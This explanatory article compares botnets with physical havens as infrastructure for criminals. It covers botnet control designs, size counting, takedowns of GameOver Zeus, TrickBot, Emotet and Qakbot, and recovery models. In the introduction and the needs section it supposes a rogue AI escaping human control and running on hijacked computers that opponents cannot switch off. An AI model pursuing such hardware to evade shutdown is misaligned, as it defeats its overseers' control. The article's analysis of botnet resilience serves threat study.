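# Botnets and hijacked machines as an alternative to physical havens, for criminals and for a rogue AI

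## What botnets and physical havens each provide

A botnet is a set of computers or other internet-connected devices, called bots, that one operator can command remotely without the owners' consent. Criminals use botnets to send spam, knock websites offline with floods of traffic and steal bank details. In *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues described botnets as the primary means by which cybercriminals do such work. The bots may be in homes in a hundred countries, and the operator doesn't need to have visited any of those countries.

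A physical haven, which is the older option, is a place where illicit operators can keep people and equipment because authority there is weak, absent or complicit. It may be a country that declines to arrest or extradite certain criminals, a region that no government really controls, or a single building whose owner has an arrangement with the local police. Nearly every machine in a botnet is within reach of some police force, but the machines are so numerous and spread across so many jurisdictions that no force can seize them all.

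Some two decades of botnets, and of attacks on them, provide evidence on whether criminals who spread an operation over hijacked computers still need territory. The same question applies to a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control and against its developers' or operators' intent. Such a system would need hardware that its opponents could not simply switch off, and it might turn to hijacked computers. The answer may differ for criminals and a rogue AI because they need different things.

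### One infected computer

Suppose a teenager downloads a pirated video game onto the family computer. The game works, but the download also installs a free VPN program (software that promises private browsing) with a hidden component that lets a stranger use the machine. According to the FBI's *Guidance on the 911 S5 Residential Proxy Service* (2024), 911 S5, one of the largest services of its kind, obtained its machines this way, installing both the VPN and the hidden component without the owners' knowledge.

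The computer is now a bot, and it begins regularly contacting a control server, a computer that sends bots their orders. Torpig, the data-stealing malware that Stone-Gross and colleagues studied in 2009, sent stolen data to a control server every twenty minutes. Mebroot, the program that installed Torpig, contacted a separate server every two hours to report its state and collect updates. Whoever runs the control server is the operator, or "botmaster" in much of the technical literature.

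If the operator has no particular use for this family's computer, they can sell access to it. One way is through a loader, malware that mainly installs other malware, often for paying customers. The security news site Krebs on Security (2024) described loaders as "tiny, custom-made programs" that surreptitiously put malware on a machine. The customer might be a ransomware gang looking for a way into a company, or a thief who wants passwords. Caballero, in an early account of this trade, gave prices for a thousand infected computers that ranged from $7 in Asia to $180 in the United States and some European countries. Torpig seems to have had customers too. Its copies carried a dozen different labels but behaved alike, and the researchers' most convincing explanation was that each label marked a buyer's share of the stolen data.

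The operator can also sell the home's internet connection as a residential proxy, which lets strangers route their traffic through the home. A customer picks a country, and often a city. The websites he visits then receive the family's IP address instead of his, and if the police trace the connection, it leads to the family. The FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) gives the example of a criminal who has a stolen bank password and rents an IP address in the victim's city, which makes the bank less likely to flag the login.

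Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) describes a botnet of more than 1.3 million television set-top boxes. Google concluded that their Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong Technology, had deliberately built the backdoor that enrolled them. Owners had done nothing riskier than plug in a new box. Videostrong sold access to criminal affiliates and loaded their programs onto the boxes, so the affiliates did not have to infect the boxes themselves. Some of these programs were used for advertising fraud, some turned the boxes into residential proxies, and some loaded more malware. Krebs (2026) reported in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that the same backdoor was also found in karaoke machines and telehealth devices.

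Residential proxy networks and botnets only partly overlap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) says that malware infects very few of the devices in residential proxy networks. Most run seemingly normal apps or browser extensions that also relay strangers' traffic. Some owners agreed to this for a little money, others agreed unknowingly by accepting terms they had not read, and others never had a choice. The network counts as a botnet only where consent is missing, which is often hard to tell from outside.

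### What an illicit operation needs

An illicit operation that runs over the internet needs machines, power to run them, connectivity, concealment, safety for its people, and a way to receive money. Physical havens and botnets meet different needs on this list.

| Need | Physical haven | Botnet |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Space for them; the operator must buy or rent the equipment | Many ordinary devices, already running, but no dependable servers |
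| Power | A local supply, at the operator's expense | The victims' supply, at the victims' expense |
| Connectivity | A few lines, which outside carriers may be able to cut | One connection per home or office, over many providers |
| Concealment | Often little; protection comes from the authorities' inaction | Strong for traffic, which mixes with that of ordinary households |
| Safety for people | The main thing it offers | None |
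| A way to receive money | Sometimes, through local banks or officials who ask no questions | Things to sell, but no means of collecting and keeping the proceeds |

Botnets are best at concealment. A data center's address can get a bad reputation, and websites then block it. Home addresses are harder to judge, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, because providers reassign them regularly and because the same device may carry both a criminal's traffic and the household's own browsing. A website that blocks a home address also blocks the household using it.

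An operator cannot easily run a business from a botnet alone, because the devices' owners switch them off, unplug them and replace them. The bots also need a control server that they can find. The operator of 911 S5 managed about 150 dedicated servers, 76 of them leased from American companies, according to court documents reported in SiliconANGLE's *Department of Justice says it has taken down a large botnet* (2024). Other operators use bulletproof hosting, which means renting servers from a provider that ignores abuse complaints and legal requests. This amounts to renting a small piece of a haven. Defenders have used similar providers. When Stone-Gross and colleagues took over the Torpig botnet, they rented from two companies known for not answering complaints, so that nobody would shut down their server by mistake.

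A botnet does almost nothing to meet its operators' needs for safety and money, and police target both. In one week of May 2025, a coalition of European and North American authorities moved against several families of loaders. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) lists the results: more than 300 servers taken down, 650 domain names neutralized, €3.5 million in cryptocurrency seized and international arrest warrants for 20 people. The list includes no victims' computers. In the 911 S5 case, officers also searched homes and seized about $30 million in assets, according to the Justice Department statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Justice Department Took Down the 911 S5 Botnet* (2024). Police in Singapore arrested the man accused of running the botnet, whose bots were spread across the world.

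A rogue AI would have different needs. Avoiding prison is the need that most clearly calls for territory, and an AI might not have it unless it depended on human helpers. But it would need far more computing power, because running a capable AI model takes much more than relaying someone's web traffic.

### How to measure resilience

People call a botnet resilient when it recovers from an attack, but use the same word for a haven that nobody manages to attack. Breaking resilience into three measures makes the two easier to compare.

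The *share of capacity lost* is the fraction of an operation's capacity that an attack removes, or 1 − C₁/C₀, where C₀ is the capacity just before the attack and C₁ the capacity just after. For a proxy service, a sensible measure of capacity is the number of devices online at once. The *time to recover* runs from the attack until capacity returns to its old level, or to some stated fraction of it. The *cost of recovery* covers the money and labor needed to rebuild, and also the risk of being caught, since registering new domains and recruiting new partners gives investigators new chances to find the operator.

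A proxy network can lose many of its devices and still recover quickly. IPIDEA, a Chinese network that Google disrupted in January 2026, lost 40 percent of its devices and replaced them within weeks, according to *The Invisible Army*, by the security company GreyNoise. Those figures don't measure the cost of recovery. Google (2026), in its account of a later action against the proxy network NetNut, reports that operators who lose their own devices begin buying capacity from competitors and in effect become resellers. Their customers may notice no change, but the operators now pay for capacity they used to take for free.

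Buying new infections can also be cheap. At the prices Caballero reported, 100,000 replacement computers would cost between $700 and $18,000. That covers only the bots, so an operator who has lost his control servers, savings or programmer has to replace those by other means.

A physical haven, by contrast, tends to fail all at once. It may lose nothing for years because the local authorities leave it alone, then lose everything in a day when they change their minds. Its average yearly loss could look very low until then. To recover, its operators would have to find another willing authority and move people and equipment there, which is slow and expensive even when possible.

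### Why botnet sizes mislead

Estimates of the share of capacity lost depend on an accurate count of bots, but many published counts are of IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections on the internet. The figure of 19 million for 911 S5, for example, is a count of addresses, and the indictment gives the number of computers only as "millions".

Internet providers often give a customer a new address after a day or less, so one computer can appear in the records many times. Stone-Gross and colleagues measured how much this inflated the count for the Torpig botnet. They worked out which domain names the bots would contact next and registered them before the operators did. For ten days in early 2009, they ran a sinkhole, a server on which defenders receive the traffic that bots meant for their operator. Torpig sent an identifier derived from each machine's hard disk. Using this and a few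 other details, the team counted 182,800 bots, excluding 114 machines that apparently belonged to researchers and other curious visitors. In the same ten days, 1,247,642 addresses contacted the server, nearly seven times the number of bots, and one computer used 694 addresses.

The distortion also differed from country to country. German bots averaged about 13 addresses each and American bots about three, so counting addresses made Germany appear to have twice as many infections as the United States when it had fewer than half as many. The count also became less accurate the longer the team watched, because more than three quarters of the new bots appeared in the first 48 hours, while new addresses kept appearing at an average of 4,690 an hour.

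Counting addresses can also understate the number of bots, because homes and offices commonly connect several devices through one public address. Among machines on such private networks, the team found 9,336 bots behind 2,753 addresses.

A botnet's size depends on which devices are counted. *Size Matters, But What Does It Mean?* (Monrose, 2007) distinguishes a botnet's footprint, all the machines it has ever infected, from its live population, the bots connected at the same moment. Only the live population can carry out an order immediately. It rises and falls with the owners' habits. GreyNoise, for example, found that traffic from Indian home IP addresses dropped by 34 percent at night.

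A small invented botnet shows how these counts come apart. It has ten bots.

- Six are in separate homes whose provider changes every address at midnight. Their owners use them each morning and each evening.
- Three are in one office, share one permanent address and run only during working hours.
- One is in a seventh home with a permanent address and runs only in the evening.

A researcher watches from noon on Monday to noon on the following Monday. Midnight passes seven times, so six of the home computers each appear under eight addresses, or 48 in all. The office and the seventh home add one address each, for a total of 50. At most seven bots are online at once, in the evening. If the owners of fifteen other infected machines had cleaned or discarded them over the previous year, the footprint would be 25. One could therefore truthfully report this botnet as having 50, 25, 10 or 7 members.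 If the office cleaned its three computers, the botnet would lose 30 percent of its bots, 2 percent of its weekly addresses and none of its evening peak.

Researchers can correct for part of this. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, by Böck, Levin and colleagues, bases its correction on how long each internet provider waits before changing a customer's address. If that time is *d* and the researcher watches for a time *T*, one machine will show on average 1 + *T*/*d* addresses, so dividing the number of addresses by that figure estimates the number of machines. In the invented case, *T* is seven days and *d* is one, so the estimate from the 48 addresses is six computers, which is correct. The office's three machines still count as one, because a list of addresses doesn't show how many machines share each address. On 28-day records of two real botnets, Hajime and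 Mirai, the team estimated that its method was 51.6 and 69.1 percent more accurate, respectively, than the best earlier methods.

Most published figures have not been corrected in this way. In March 2011 the European Union's network security agency warned that there was plenty of incentive to exaggerate botnet sizes, according to eWeek's *botnet sizes exaggerated to gain more funding for defenses survey*. Published figures can also be too low. Ben Brundage, whose company Synthient helped with the action against Videostrong's botnet, told Krebs that the figure of 1.3 million boxes was "highly conservative".

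Measuring how much a takedown achieved requires before and after counts of the same kind. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reported that Kimwolf, another botnet of Android television boxes, had between 1.36 and 1.83 million active addresses a day in early December 2025. It cautioned that its cumulative total of 2.7 million addresses did not mean 2.7 million devices. Security Affairs' *Massive Android botnet Kimwolf infects millions, strikes with DDoS* gave a cumulative figure of 3.66 million and reported that takedowns cut the daily number to about 200,000. The fair comparison is with the daily peak of 1.83 million, which gives a loss of 89 percent. Using the cumulative figure instead gives a loss of 95 percent and roughly halves the share of the network that the operators appear to have kept.

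## How botnets are controlled and how they are taken down

A takedown can shut down a botnet without cleaning any of the infected computers if the bots can no longer receive commands from their operator. How much of the botnet's capacity a takedown removes therefore depends on how the operator sends those commands.

### Control designs

The simplest design has a few control servers. The operator can write their numerical addresses into the malware, but a domain name is more useful because he can point it at a new server when he loses the old one. This makes the name a better target for defenders than the server. When McColo, a hosting company whose customers were almost all criminals, went offline in 2008, spam fell by about two thirds. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) recounts that spam then returned to its old level as botnets moved to other hosts. Defenders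 can also lose a domain name after seizing it. The operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, bribed a registrar to give theirs back.

Some operators put layers of relays between the bots and the servers. In a technique called fast flux, a domain name points to a rapidly changing set of infected computers, which pass traffic to a hidden server. Waledac, a spam botnet that appeared in 2008, had ordinary bots at the bottom, relays in the middle and central servers at the top. Seizing relays achieves little, since the operator can replace them with other bots. Defenders have to seize the domain name or find the servers at the top. *Marked for Disruption*, a 2021 study of malware delivery, notes that operators also spread their servers over several regions.

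Other malware computes a new list of domain names every day or week. The operator computes the same list in advance and registers one of the names. Defenders who work out the formula can do the same, as Stone-Gross and colleagues did with Torpig, but they must block every name, because the operator may regain every bot that tries one they missed. GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole bank logins, could generate 1,000 names a week, and the Conficker worm generated 50,000 a day. Blocking so many requires help from the registries that run .com, .ru and other domains.

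A peer-to-peer botnet doesn't need a central server. Each bot keeps a list of other bots, its peers, and regularly contacts them to exchange orders and newer lists. Most such botnets accept only orders that carry the operator's digital signature, so outsiders can't issue their own. But a bot can't verify who its peers are, so defenders can pose as peers and gradually fill the bots' lists with the addresses of machines they control, called sinkholes, until no real peers remain.

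A bot can also look up its server's address on a public service, for example in a social media profile. Blocking the whole service would cut off its ordinary users, so defenders ask the company to remove the address. The operator may then post it elsewhere, if the malware is programmed to check there. But nobody can delete an entry from a public blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency. Glupteba, a botnet that Google disrupted in 2021, could read backup addresses from Bitcoin transactions. Defenders can also read these addresses and try to take down the servers.

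### How many botnets had a backup

Nadji and colleagues tested how often operators prepared for the loss of their servers. They took 45 botnets that the security company Damballa was tracking in April 2013, ran the malware in a laboratory, simulated the failure of its servers, and watched what the malware did next. Two botnets generated new domain names, one had a peer-to-peer backup, 17 had only a fixed set of spare addresses, and 25 had no backup. Nadji and colleagues concluded that defenders could probably disable the last two groups, 42 botnets in all, by taking domain names alone. They didn't carry out the takedowns, however, and one company's list may not represent botnets in general.

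The team also examined three takedowns that Microsoft had carried out. They used an American internet provider's records to find other domain names that had recently pointed to the same servers, and compared how often customers' computers looked up those names and the ones Microsoft had targeted. When Microsoft acted against the Kelihos spam botnet in 2011, lookups of the names in the court order stopped that day, but the malware had a peer-to-peer backup and new variants soon appeared. The 2012 action against 3322.org, a service that hosted many malicious domain names, was much less complete. Names with known links to malware drew almost 14 times as many lookups as the names Microsoft redirected.

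In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues studied the harder case of peer-to-peer botnets. In November 2012 they measured eleven from the Kelihos, Sality, ZeroAccess and Zeus families. They crawled the networks by asking each bot for its list of peers, then contacting those peers in turn. In a day, this found 22,351 addresses in the larger of two Sality networks. A sensor, a fake peer that waited for bots to contact it, found 912,090. The crawler missed so many because Sality's lists included only bots that could accept incoming connections, and most computers behind home routers can't.

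The researchers then tried small-scale attacks on the live networks. Kelihos and ZeroAccess bots readily replaced their peers with sinkholes. Sality was far more resistant because each bot rated its peers by their past behavior and kept the ones with good ratings. Bots in the Zeus variant, better known as GameOver Zeus, blocked machines that contacted them too often. After a week without updates, they also tried other ways to reconnect, including generated domain names. Rossow and colleagues expected sinkholing Zeus to fail eventually unless defenders also closed these backup routes.

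A botnet's age was a poor guide to the strength of its design. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived peer-to-peer families, although sinkholing it looked fairly easy. Researchers sinkholed two versions of Kelihos, in September 2011 and March 2012, but a third was running by November 2012.

### The defenders' tools

Seizing servers or domain names separates the operator from the bots but leaves the malware in place. If defenders redirect the bots to a sinkhole, a server that the defenders control, they also learn the IP addresses that infected machines connect from. Internet providers and national computer emergency teams can then notify the owners, who may not clean their machines.

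In a remote uninstall, defenders who have taken over a botnet's channel send the bots a command that disables or removes the malware, without needing the machines' owners to act. In April 2011 the FBI seized the servers of Coreflood, which stole bank logins, and replaced them with servers that sent commands to disable it, according to eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* (2011). Police later sent uninstallers to the bots of Emotet and Qakbot, two large loaders. This method doesn't remove other malware that the bot has already installed or close the security hole that let the infection in. If the malware checks that commands are signed, defenders also need the operator's key or a way around the check.

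Arrests remove people who could rebuild a botnet, though their code and colleagues may remain. After Russian authorities arrested the operators of Dyre, a similar program called TrickBot appeared in 2016. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, of the security company Check Point, describe it as Dyre's successor, citing extensive similarities in the code.

### Legal authority to touch victims' machines

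In the United States, a judge can normally authorize a search only within their own district, which is a problem when a botnet covers the whole country. An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, in force since December 2016, created two exceptions for remote searches of computers. One applies when someone has used technology to conceal a computer's location. The other, which closely matches the case of botnets, applies to hacking investigations in which the damaged computers are in five or more districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners. The Justice Department used the amended rule against the Kelihos botnet in April 2017.

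Senator Ron Wyden and civil liberties groups objected that the amendment would let one judge authorize the government to hack thousands or even millions of computers, most of them belonging to victims. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe specifically what officers will search, and critics doubted that a warrant for so many unknown machines could do so. They also warned that government code might damage the computers. The Justice Department replied that the change only settled which judge could hear an application, and that without it investigators would have to apply separately in as many as 94 districts. An American warrant also does not authorize a search under another country's law, and many of the bots may be abroad.

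Takedowns that don't touch the victims' machines usually rely on civil court orders, and these have also been criticized. Nadji and colleagues noted that the orders in all three Microsoft cases were filed under seal, so outsiders could not check them. The 3322.org order covered the listed domains and any others "later determined to be associated with malware activity", which they thought removed much of the order's protection against mistakes. In the third case, against a botnet built with the Zeus malware, Microsoft redirected domain names that were not in the order and disrupted another group's sinkhole.

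### GameOver Zeus, 2014

GameOver Zeus had backup control methods that most botnets in Nadji's sample lacked. Its bots passed orders to one another and used generated domain names if they lost their peers. They sent stolen data through relays to back-end servers. The FBI estimated the thefts at more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. The botnet also distributed Cryptolocker, which encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom.

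On May 30, 2014, several companies and police from more than ten countries attacked all three layers at once. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes the steps. The defenders had worked out the formula for the domain names in advance and directed those names to sinkholes. They spread a false list of peers through the network, which cut the bots off from one another and connected them to the sinkhole. They also took the background servers offline so the operators could not undo the work in the first few hours. Civil and criminal court orders in Pittsburgh authorized the redirection and let the FBI collect the victims' addresses. The Justice Department said it never accessed the contents of the victims' computers.

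The U.S. Department of Justice reported that by July all or nearly all of the active bots were communicating only with the court-approved server. According to CRN's *DOJ*, the number of infected computers fell from 200,407 on June 6 to 137,863 on July 7. The Justice Department had earlier estimated the botnet's size at 500,000 to 1 million, and CrowdStrike at more than 2 million. CrowdStrike noted that researchers' monitoring tools and earlier attacks had made the data less reliable.

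The operators never recovered the old network, but they built a smaller one. Brett Stone-Gross, who had helped with the takedown, warned at the time that "nothing" stopped them from rebuilding from scratch, according to eWeek's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*. On July 10 another botnet, Cutwail, began sending spam that carried a new version of the malware. Its design was weaker. It had no peer-to-peer layer and relied on central servers and a new formula for domain names, as Sophos' *Gameover Zeus re-emerges without peer-to-peer capability* reports. By late July, two months after the takedown, five sinkholes had recorded at least 12,353 addresses, according to Threatpost's *Gameover Zeus Botnet Rebuilds*. That is about 6 percent of the number of infected computers counted in June, though addresses and computers are not quite comparable.

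### Why recruitment matters

A simple model shows why some botnets recover quickly. Suppose a botnet gains *r* new bots a day and loses a fraction *d* of its bots each day, as owners clean or discard their machines. A botnet of *N* bots then changes in size by *r* − *dN* a day. It stops growing when gains equal losses, at *N* = *r*/*d*. With *r* = 5,000 and *d* = 0.05, it levels off at 100,000 bots.

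If defenders remove 90 percent of the bots but leave recruitment unchanged, the botnet has 100,000 − 90,000*e*^(−0.05*t*) bots after *t* days. Its shortfall from 100,000 halves every ln 2/0.05 days, or about 14. If the defenders also cut recruitment to 500 a day, the botnet stays at 500/0.05 = 10,000 bots.

| Days after the action | Remove 90% of bots | Cut recruitment by 90% | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
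| 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 14 | 55,000 | 55,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 80,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 60 | 96,000 | 14,000 | 10,000 |

Cutting recruitment achieves nothing on the first day, but after two weeks it has done as much as removing 90,000 bots. After a month, the botnet is less than half the size it would otherwise be.

The daily loss rate also determines how quickly a botnet recovers. The fall in GameOver Zeus infections implies a loss rate of about 1.2 percent a day, if few new machines were joining. At that rate, closing half the gap would take 57 days instead of 14. Rossow and colleagues recorded up to 25,000 new Zeus infections in a day, so recruitment can be much faster than in the example.

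In the model, recruitment doesn't depend on the botnet's size. That assumption is reasonable if the operator buys infections from a loader or pays someone to send spam, but not for a worm, where existing bots infect new ones and removing bots therefore slows recruitment. The model also includes only bots that the operator can still command. A successful sinkhole can reduce that number to zero while thousands of computers remain infected.

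### TrickBot, 2020

One way to disrupt a botnet is to send its bots a false address for their control server, as happened to TrickBot in 2020. TrickBot stole bank logins and installed other malware, including the Ryuk ransomware. On September 22 and October 1, its bots received a new configuration file that gave the server address as 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. A bot that followed the file would have tried to get its orders from its own machine. According to Lawfare, American officials later attributed the operation to US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force.

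Microsoft and its partners began their own action that October with a court order against TrickBot's servers. According to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020), they found 69 servers and disabled 62. The other seven were hijacked devices such as routers, which internet providers had to clean without cutting off their owners. When the operators tried to add 59 new servers, Microsoft went back to court and disabled 58 of them. By October 18, it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers.

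Microsoft said it had found and disabled new servers in under three hours. If the operators added about eight servers a day and each lasted three hours, about one would be running at any time, which fits the single new server that remained. The number stays that low only while defenders keep disabling servers that quickly. Microsoft said it aimed only to disrupt TrickBot around the US election on November 3. It reported that the operators were busy rebuilding and had turned to a rival group to distribute their malware.

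TrickBot was operating again within a few weeks because it had a backup configuration for reaching its servers, according to Haas, an analyst at the security company Cofense. Ladutska and colleagues counted more than 140,000 victims in 149 countries over about a year from November 2020, and ranked TrickBot as the most common malware family in May, June and September 2021. Without a matching count from before the action, we can't tell whether TrickBot regained its full size, but the 94 percent figure is clearly a poor measure of its lasting losses.

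### What happens to the market

Even if one operator never returns, competitors may take his customers. The best measurements of this come from studies of booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for a few dollars a month. Some booters use botnets, while many bounce traffic off other people's misconfigured servers. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter sites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers and found that attacks fell only temporarily.

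*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger campaign. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours. A second wave in May 2023 hit 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned after a median of 42 hours. Most of the returning sites had names very similar to their old ones.

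Booters found it harder to win back their customers, and the domains that replaced those seized in the first wave drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals. But the number of attacks, which matters more to victims, recovered much faster. Vu and colleagues compared records from two networks of decoy servers, alerts from the security company Netscout, and the booters' own published totals. After allowing for trends and seasons, they found that the first wave had cut attacks by 20 to 40 percent for at most about six weeks. Even this may overstate the effect, because attacks often fall around Christmas. The second wave had no clear effect on attacks.

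The recovery seems to have come from new, smaller booters. Two large booters, which together accounted for more than half of the attacks booters reported, survived both waves. In the model's terms, the police removed many sellers but hardly changed the rate at which new ones entered the market.

The campaign did affect some people. Two operators openly gave up, and forum users became more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier. Britain's National Crime Agency had set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, and some forum users began telling others to avoid such sites altogether. In an earlier campaign, from December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that such attacks were illegal. The advertisements cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while those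 on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

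## Emotet and Qakbot: seizure, removal and return

Police attacked Emotet and Qakbot, two of the largest loaders, more thoroughly than they attack most botnets. They seized control servers, took over communication with the bots and made the bots delete the malware, but both loaders came back within a year.

### Emotet's business

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program that stole from bank customers by recording the traffic between their computers and their banks. Around 2017, its operators switched entirely to selling other gangs access to infected computers (Boyarchuk, Mariani et al., *Keeping Up with the Emotets*, 2023). The buyers, who included the gangs behind TrickBot and the Ryuk ransomware, stole data from the machines or installed ransomware on them.

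Emotet spread mainly by email. Its bots copied victims' messages, contacts and email passwords, which the operators used to send replies that seemed to continue real conversations. Each reply carried a Word document that asked the reader to "enable macros", the small programs that Office files can contain. Doing so installed Emotet. Recruitment therefore depended partly on the botnet's size, as it does with a worm, and an operator who lost every bot would need another way to start again.

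The group spent little on infrastructure compared with the money it moved. Britain's National Crime Agency found that $10.5 million passed through the group's accounts on one cryptocurrency platform over two years, according to Wired-Gov's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021). The group spent almost $500,000 on its infrastructure in the same period. The $10.5 million may not all have been profit.

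In 2019 Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network carrier Lumen, saw an average of 40,000 Emotet bots a day and more than 300 control servers in a month, as it reported in *Emotet Redux* (2022). Up to 80 percent of those servers were themselves infected computers, which relayed traffic to machines the operators ran.

### The seizure and the uninstall

Authorities in eight countries acted against Emotet in the last week of January 2021. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists the countries as the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine. The authorities took at least 700 servers offline, by the National Crime Agency's count. In Ukraine, police searched homes and caught two people who, according to Boyarchuk and colleagues, had set up and managed the network's infrastructure.

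The police used Emotet's own update system to deal with the malware still on victims' computers. Emotet's bots regularly downloaded new versions of the malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that foreign police replaced the malware on servers in their countries with a file of their own. Once bots had downloaded this file as a routine update, they contacted police servers instead, and the operators could no longer reach them.

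The police also set the malware to remove itself on April 25, 2021. In the meantime, national computer emergency teams received information about the victims so they could begin warning them. Victims needed the warning because the police file left any other malware in place.

The takedown was about as complete as possible by the first of the three measures, the share of capacity lost. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) describes the uninstall as effectively wiping out the entire botnet. Computers that were disconnected or switched off throughout may have escaped, but they would have been of little use to an operator with no servers.

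### Why Emotet came back

On November 14, 2021, 292 days after the seizure, Emotet reappeared. The security researcher Luca Ebach noticed TrickBot installing it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. TrickBot had survived the American actions against it in 2020, and its operators could give Emotet a first set of bots without sending any spam. Some of the computers may have been former Emotet bots, since Emotet had often installed TrickBot and the police file did not remove such programs.

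Cryptolaemus, a group of researchers who had helped the police map Emotet, told The Record that the two gangs had cooperated in this way before, and said "we knew it could be a way to come back". An FBI specialist had also told reporters after the seizure that the bureau wasn't "naïve" about efforts to rebuild, according to CyberScoop.

An allied botnet made Emotet's return possible, but someone also had to decide to rebuild it. The security company AdvIntel traced that decision to a former member of the Ryuk group, who persuaded a former Emotet operator to do so, according to Anvilogic's *Why the Emotet Resurgence by AdvIntel* (2021). In the version that Security Affairs reported, Conti, a ransomware gang with close ties to TrickBot, persuaded the operator. The takedown had left such gangs short of good access to company networks. Other loaders, including BazarLoader and IcedID, had filled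 part of the gap, but AdvIntel thought none could match Emotet.

Several other accounts of the return, including Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken*, also rely on AdvIntel, so the story of who persuaded whom comes largely from one company's intelligence. There is better evidence of demand for Emotet. Intel 471, another security company, concluded from Conti's internal chats, leaked in early 2022, and from its own monitoring that Conti's affiliates depended heavily on Emotet.

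Police had evidently not arrested everyone who could run the botnet. On the day they announced the seizure, John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, had warned in CyberScoop's *US, European police say they’ve disrupted the notorious Emotet botnet* that success often depends less on seizing infrastructure than on detaining the main people for a long time.

### How far Emotet recovered

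The operators had a steady set of control servers again in November 2021, but Black Lotus Labs saw few bots until mid-January 2022, almost a year after the seizure. By early March it had counted about 130,000 bots in 179 countries. This count is usually compared with the 1.6 million infected computers that police found in 2021, which would put the new botnet at 8 percent of its old size.

That comparison understates the new botnet's growth, because the police total of 1.6 million built up over about nine and a half months, from April 2020 to January 2021. Dividing each total by its number of days gives about 5,500 bots a day for the old botnet and 1,200 for the new one. If nearly all the new bots joined after mid-January, the new botnet's rate from then on was about 2,700 a day. By this rough measure, Emotet was adding bots at a fifth to a half of its former rate.

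Even these fractions may be too low. The police counted IP addresses, which probably overstates the old botnet's size, while a single carrier sees only part of the internet's traffic, which understates the new one's. AdvIntel reported a far higher figure, 1,267,598 infections during 2022, according to SensorsTechForum's *Emotet Malware Activity 2022* (2022). But AdvIntel's count peaked in June and July, and the security company ESET saw no significant activity that summer. Whether Emotet ever regained its old size therefore depends on which count one accepts.

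The rebuilt botnet also fluctuated in size. Just after March 4, Black Lotus Labs saw it drop to 2,855 bots and 36 control servers, and within days it had 6,435 bots and 62 servers. The operators had stopped using infected computers as relays, at least at first, but they split the botnet into two parts with separate encryption keys and servers. Boyarchuk and colleagues extracted 328 server addresses from samples collected in the first half of 2022 and found only one that both parts used, so seizing one part's servers would have left the other running. The old Emotet had three such parts, but this had not protected it from a simultaneous attack on all three.

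In the end, a change to Microsoft Office probably stopped Emotet. At the end of July 2022, Microsoft finished blocking macros by default in documents from the internet. WeLiveSecurity (2023), ESET's research site, reports that Emotet infections then dropped sharply. ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* describes a later return to mass spam, but many emails need not mean many infections. In March 2023 the operators ran three campaigns, each smaller than the last, and tried different kinds of attachment. One still relied on the macros that Microsoft had blocked.

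ESET saw no activity from either part of the botnet after the beginning of April 2023. It could not confirm a rumor that the operators had sold one or both parts that January, but it found new code in one part that looked like the work of someone trying to understand how the program ran. Police did not name Emotet as a target in any of the later actions described below.

The police had removed Emotet's bots, but its method of infection still worked. Microsoft blocked that method without removing the existing bots, and the botnet faded within nine months. The recruitment model predicts this, although Emotet's operators may also have had reasons to quit that outsiders can't see.

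Nobody has published what the rebuilding cost. Judging by earlier spending, infrastructure probably cost about $250,000 a year, which a group moving millions could afford. The larger burdens were ten months without sales, dependence on TrickBot, and a great deal of programming. The operators replaced the encryption, disguised the code more thoroughly and wrote two new components to tell real victims from researchers' test machines. The new components suggest that they feared another infiltration.

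### The Qakbot operation of August 2023

Qakbot, also called Qbot, appeared in 2007, before Emotet. Like Emotet, it began as a bank-theft program and later became a loader for ransomware gangs, among them Conti, REvil and Black Basta. In the first half of 2023 it accounted for nearly a third of the loader infections that the security company Reliaquest observed, according to Krebs on Security (2023).

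Investigators first gained access to the online panel the criminals used to monitor and command the Qakbot botnet. With court approval, they began the takedown on August 25, 2023. They redirected the bots' traffic to FBI-controlled servers, which sent each bot a command to download a file that uninstalled Qakbot. With Emotet, police had waited three months between cutting off the operators and removing the malware. The FBI did both at once, so Qakbot's operators had no time to win back bots that still carried their program.

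Like the Emotet file, the uninstaller left other malware in place. It also did not protect people whose passwords the criminals had already stolen. Investigators recovered more than 6.5 million stolen credentials and passed them to services where people can check whether theirs are included.

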